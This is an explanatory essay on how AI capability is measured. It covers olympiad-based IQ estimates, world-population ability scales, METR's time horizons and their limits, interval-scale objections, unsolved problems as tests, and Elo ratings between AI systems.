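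Other results suggest that top scores mean less for AI than for people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the organisation's standard for employees. This is one employer's judgement of its own kind of work, but people with comparable test results would probably have met the standard.

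### Converting rarity into IQ

Canary Institute uses olympiad results to estimate an IQ for AI in mathematics. IQ scores follow a normal curve, so each score corresponds to a degree of rarity. If only one person in N can match a system, one finds the point on the curve that a share 1/N of people exceed, measured as z standard deviations above the average. The equivalent IQ is then

IQ = 100 + 15z.

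About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, and six a year make the national olympiad team, or about one in 680,000. That rarity corresponds to a z-score of 4.67, or an IQ of 170.

| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | Equivalent IQ | First AI to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME qualifier | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |
| Olympiad team member | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof, 2024 |
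| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| Perfect olympiad score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note 3.0, 2026 |

The arithmetic is right, but the team has six members because the olympiad's rules allow each country six. A country with a thousandth of the births could also send six, and the same formula would put its team members at 145. The rarity also depends on how many people try. If, for every student who qualified, 99 others could have done so with the same training, the ability would be much more common than the achievement.

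| Assumption | Rarity | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Six places, 4.1 million births | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Twelve places, 4.1 million births | 1 in 340,000 | 168 |
| Six places, 4,100 births | 1 in 680 | 145 |
| Six places, but 100 times as many could have qualified | 1 in 6,800 | 154 |

Even an exact count of the people who could match a system would give only its rank. If the world's best mathematician became twice as good, her rank would stay the same, and so would her IQ by this method. The formula also stops working when a system surpasses every human, which is when people most want to use it. With eight billion people alive, the rarest possible ability is one in eight billion, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone alive, so its IQ in multiplication would be above 195, but the formula can't measure how far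 above.

Canary Institute makes its claim only for mathematics, and expects the method to work only for the short period when some people can still match the best systems. During that period, its figures vividly show that few people could do what a system did, but they don't measure how much better one system is than another.

### Scales based on the world's population

Olympiad contestants are an unusual group, and so are the students and crowd workers whose scores usually stand for "human level" in AI research. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose comparing AI with everyone alive. They start from the ADeLe scales, which rate how much of each ability a question demands, and define a question's level by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

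level = −log_B(p).

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1 and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues took questions with known human results from five sources, including the school surveys PISA and TIMSS and a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR. They gave a language model each question, its answer, a description of the people who had taken it and their success rate. They then asked the model to estimate the success rate for the world's population, taking into account age, schooling, language, forgetting and health.

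The researchers checked the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. The language model was given the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and had to predict the result for everyone who took the test.

| | ICAR reasoning tests | TIMSS school tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the language models' predictions | 3–4 percentage points | 12–16 percentage points |
| Correlation of the predictions with the true results | 0.92–0.98 | about 0.5–0.7 |
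| Correlation if one uses the subgroup's results unchanged | about 0.95 | about 0.83 |

On TIMSS, the unadjusted subgroup results tracked the true ones better than the language models' predictions did. TIMSS covers many countries, so it resembles the worldwide problem more closely than ICAR does. The check was easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the group the model had to predict. Going from test-takers to the whole world means estimating results for billions of people unlike anyone in the data. Romero and colleagues also warn that language models have Western biases.

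The estimates still showed a problem with the original scales, which assume a base of 10 for every ability. The fitted base was about 32 for volume (how long a question takes), 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. By these figures, about one person in 33,000 could handle a level 3 question on volume, compared with one in 130 for knowledge. A system at level 3 in both would therefore have a far rarer ability in volume than in knowledge. The base near 1 for comprehension means that questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

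These bases are uncertain, especially at the top, because few of the questions were very hard. This kind of calibration is most useful for abilities where AI is still within the human range. With a base of 10, the hardest question that anyone alive can answer is at about level 10, and human data can't be used to set the levels beyond that.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the organisation that had maintainers review AI-written patches, measures AI ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how long people take, not how long the system works, so a system with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, or fail at it.

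METR times professionals on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on the tasks several times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If a system succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at four hours, which is midway between one and 16 hours on a logarithmic scale.

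*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

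#### Running out of hard tasks

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (some accounts put the upper bound at 60). Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of METR's tasks. Finding the task length at which a system's success rate drops to 50% requires many tasks that it fails, and only about a dozen remained that the best models could not do reliably. Cotra notes that METR had often estimated how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

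With so few hard tasks, better results on easy ones can lower the estimate. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its horizon by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

METR (2026) revised its tasks and software in January, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Although the scale has no maximum, METR still warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the available tasks.

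Adding longer tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time the tasks were ready, better models might already have saturated them.

METR published an update to its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at judgement than at programming. METR had models design new AI evaluations,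 and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit the construct-specific account. They also mean that progress on open-ended work can still be measured, though people have to grade the work.

### When tests can no longer rule out a danger

If a system fails easy versions of a dangerous task even after its developer has made a serious effort to get the best performance out of it, it probably can't do the full task. A high score is less conclusive, because the test may leave out some of what the real task requires. Low scores are therefore the useful ones for safety, and systems stop getting them once a benchmark is saturated.

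Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any system with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, well below the limit, but the interval extends above the limit to 66 hours. The measurement is good evidence that the model can do tasks that take several hours, but it does little to show that the model can't do tasks that take a week.

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it released Opus 4.6. The model got top marks on tests that had ruled out a dangerous level of research ability in earlier models, so those tests could no longer rule it out. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Their opinion is informed, but outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

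Controlled studies of what people achieve with AI's help are more convincing, but they can take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Another option is to give outside evaluators access to a company's internal information, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, the assessment concluded that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR, whereas they can often check a benchmark result themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

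### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, which suggests steady progress, while time horizons have grown exponentially, which suggests rapid acceleration. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which also suggests that new benchmarks tilted the index towards reasoning, argues that neither trend can settle how fast capability is growing. That would require an interval scale, on which every step represents the same increase in capability, and Lewis thinks nobody has one.

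The same time horizons can support opposite conclusions, depending on the unit.

| Step | In minutes | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) | 289 | 6.2 |
| From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) | 426 | 1.3 |

Lewis finds it absurd that one upgrade from Anthropic, a modest step when measured in doublings, was a greater advance in minutes than everything AI had achieved before it. Lewis also found that each doubling corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points on METR's tasks, so a plot of plain scores over time looks much like a plot of doublings.

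He suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A machine whose ability rises steadily would then have a horizon that keeps doubling. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's staff were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

Equal steps on the index also aren't known to be equal gains in capability. If a test's discrimination is 1, the index's S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. That equality comes from Epoch AI's choice of curve, not from a measurement, and other curves may fit the scores about as well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine only the order of the systems.

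A score on a single benchmark depends on its designer's choices in the same way. If 60 of the 300 problems on a mathematics test are similar, a model that learns one trick may gain 20 points. The same model might have gained much less on a test with more varied problems.

#### A flat stretch in the time scale

Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder than others. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from the time it takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

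Their version predicted results on withheld tasks better than one that assumes a steady relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time. It can't show whether the relationship stays steady for tasks longer than those in the data, the range the best systems have now reached. Outside software, the time a task takes people may be of little use for predicting whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which it was a poor predictor of AI's success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically valuable tasks.

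#### Replies to the objection

Part of Nguyen and Fithian's work supports METR. Their method gives each AI system an ability score that does not involve human time, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's plot. A step on this scale multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same amount. So METR's plot may be a good record of ability on METR's tasks even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

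Lewis accepts that such a scale can have equal steps, but says it measures success at answering a set of questions. If one system wins 999 of 1,000 programming contests against another, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but it isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

The trend also holds up well against errors in the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. The check could not account for a possible bias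 from METR using stronger testers for harder tasks. It also doesn't show whether each doubling is an equal amount of progress.

Another defence is that hours of work are valuable whether or not they measure intelligence, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis has some sympathy for this view but points out that the horizon is only loosely related to productivity. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of programmers found effects of AI ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats about the speed-up.

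Many practical questions don't need an interval scale. A buyer choosing between two systems only needs to know which is better. A forecast that a system will score 90% on a certain test by next June can be checked whatever unit the forecaster used. The unit does matter when someone extends a straight line, because a trend that is straight in one unit curves in another. The best guide to which unit to use is then the accuracy of past forecasts made in it, and straight-line forecasts from the index have done fairly well so far.

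The objection therefore applies strongly to statements such as "twice as capable" or "the biggest leap yet", and much less to rankings and forecasts of particular results. It also weakens the evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024. Lewis points out that METR's time-horizon suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and that the trend steepens near the point where models finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. If the longer tasks separate systems more sharply, steady progress would look like an acceleration. The index may have a similar distortion, and if it does, its agreement with the time horizons doesn't independently confirm that progress sped up.

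### Problems that no human has solved

A test with an answer key usually can't measure ability beyond what its authors know. Unsolved problems don't have this limit, and in mathematics people can often check a solution that they couldn't have found. Canary Institute gives AI's disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture as an example. Epoch AI now has a set of unsolved problems alongside FrontierMath, and the First Proof project also collects unsolved problems and gives them to AI systems.

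Success on an unsolved problem is strong evidence of ability, since no one could have leaked the answer. Failure is much less informative because nobody knows the problem's difficulty in advance. The problem may be only slightly too hard, or it may have no solution. Open problems are therefore a poor way to rule out dangerous abilities.

Researchers can also use each problem only once, because later models may learn the published solution in training. They can still compare old and new systems by giving both a new batch at the same time. But good open problems are scarce, and small batches give noisy results. If one system solves 3 of 20 problems and another solves 5, the difference of 10 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 12.

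Testing AI on open problems depends on solutions being easier to check than to find. This is true of many problems in mathematics and programming, where training also works best. But when researchers disagree about which direction to pursue, it may take years to find out who was right. A record of AI's successes on open problems may therefore make its abilities look more general than they are.

### Comparing AI systems with each other

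Two systems can also compete directly, as in chess, where ratings kept rising after programs had passed every human player. The Elo formula gives the expected result for system A against system B:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

When AI systems are rated by competing against each other, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The odds follow the item response curve, with an opponent in place of a test, and opponents can keep getting harder to beat. However, if all systems improve equally, their ratings stay the same, so researchers have to keep old systems in the competition to measure progress.

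Even chess has begun to saturate, because the best programs make so few mistakes that games between them from the normal starting position usually end in draws. Tournament organisers now start games from positions that favour one side. This makes it possible to rank the programs again, but it tests them on positions they might never reach in ordinary play.

Most work has no rules that determine a winner, so someone has to judge. People can compare two essays or two programs, but their preferences become less reliable once they can no longer spot the errors. An AI judge might spot more, but METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that current models are not good enough to judge some subjects.

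AI systems could also write the tests. Canary Institute describes a proposal to count a system as superintelligent if it can write questions that experts can't answer even with existing tools, but whose answers are easy to verify. One objection is that such questions can be easy to make, even for a program that isn't intelligent. A simple program can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers and output the product as a number to factor. Nobody without the original primes can find the factors, but anyone can check them by multiplication.

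The proposal works better if it also requires that another AI system can solve the problem without seeing the answer. That excludes the prime-number problem for now, because other systems can't solve it either. If each system writes problems for the others, the results can also give ratings that aren't limited by human ability. But systems from the same company may find one another's problems easy because their training was similar, and a system that writes only about its own specialty will look stronger than it is. Someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI had designed for them.
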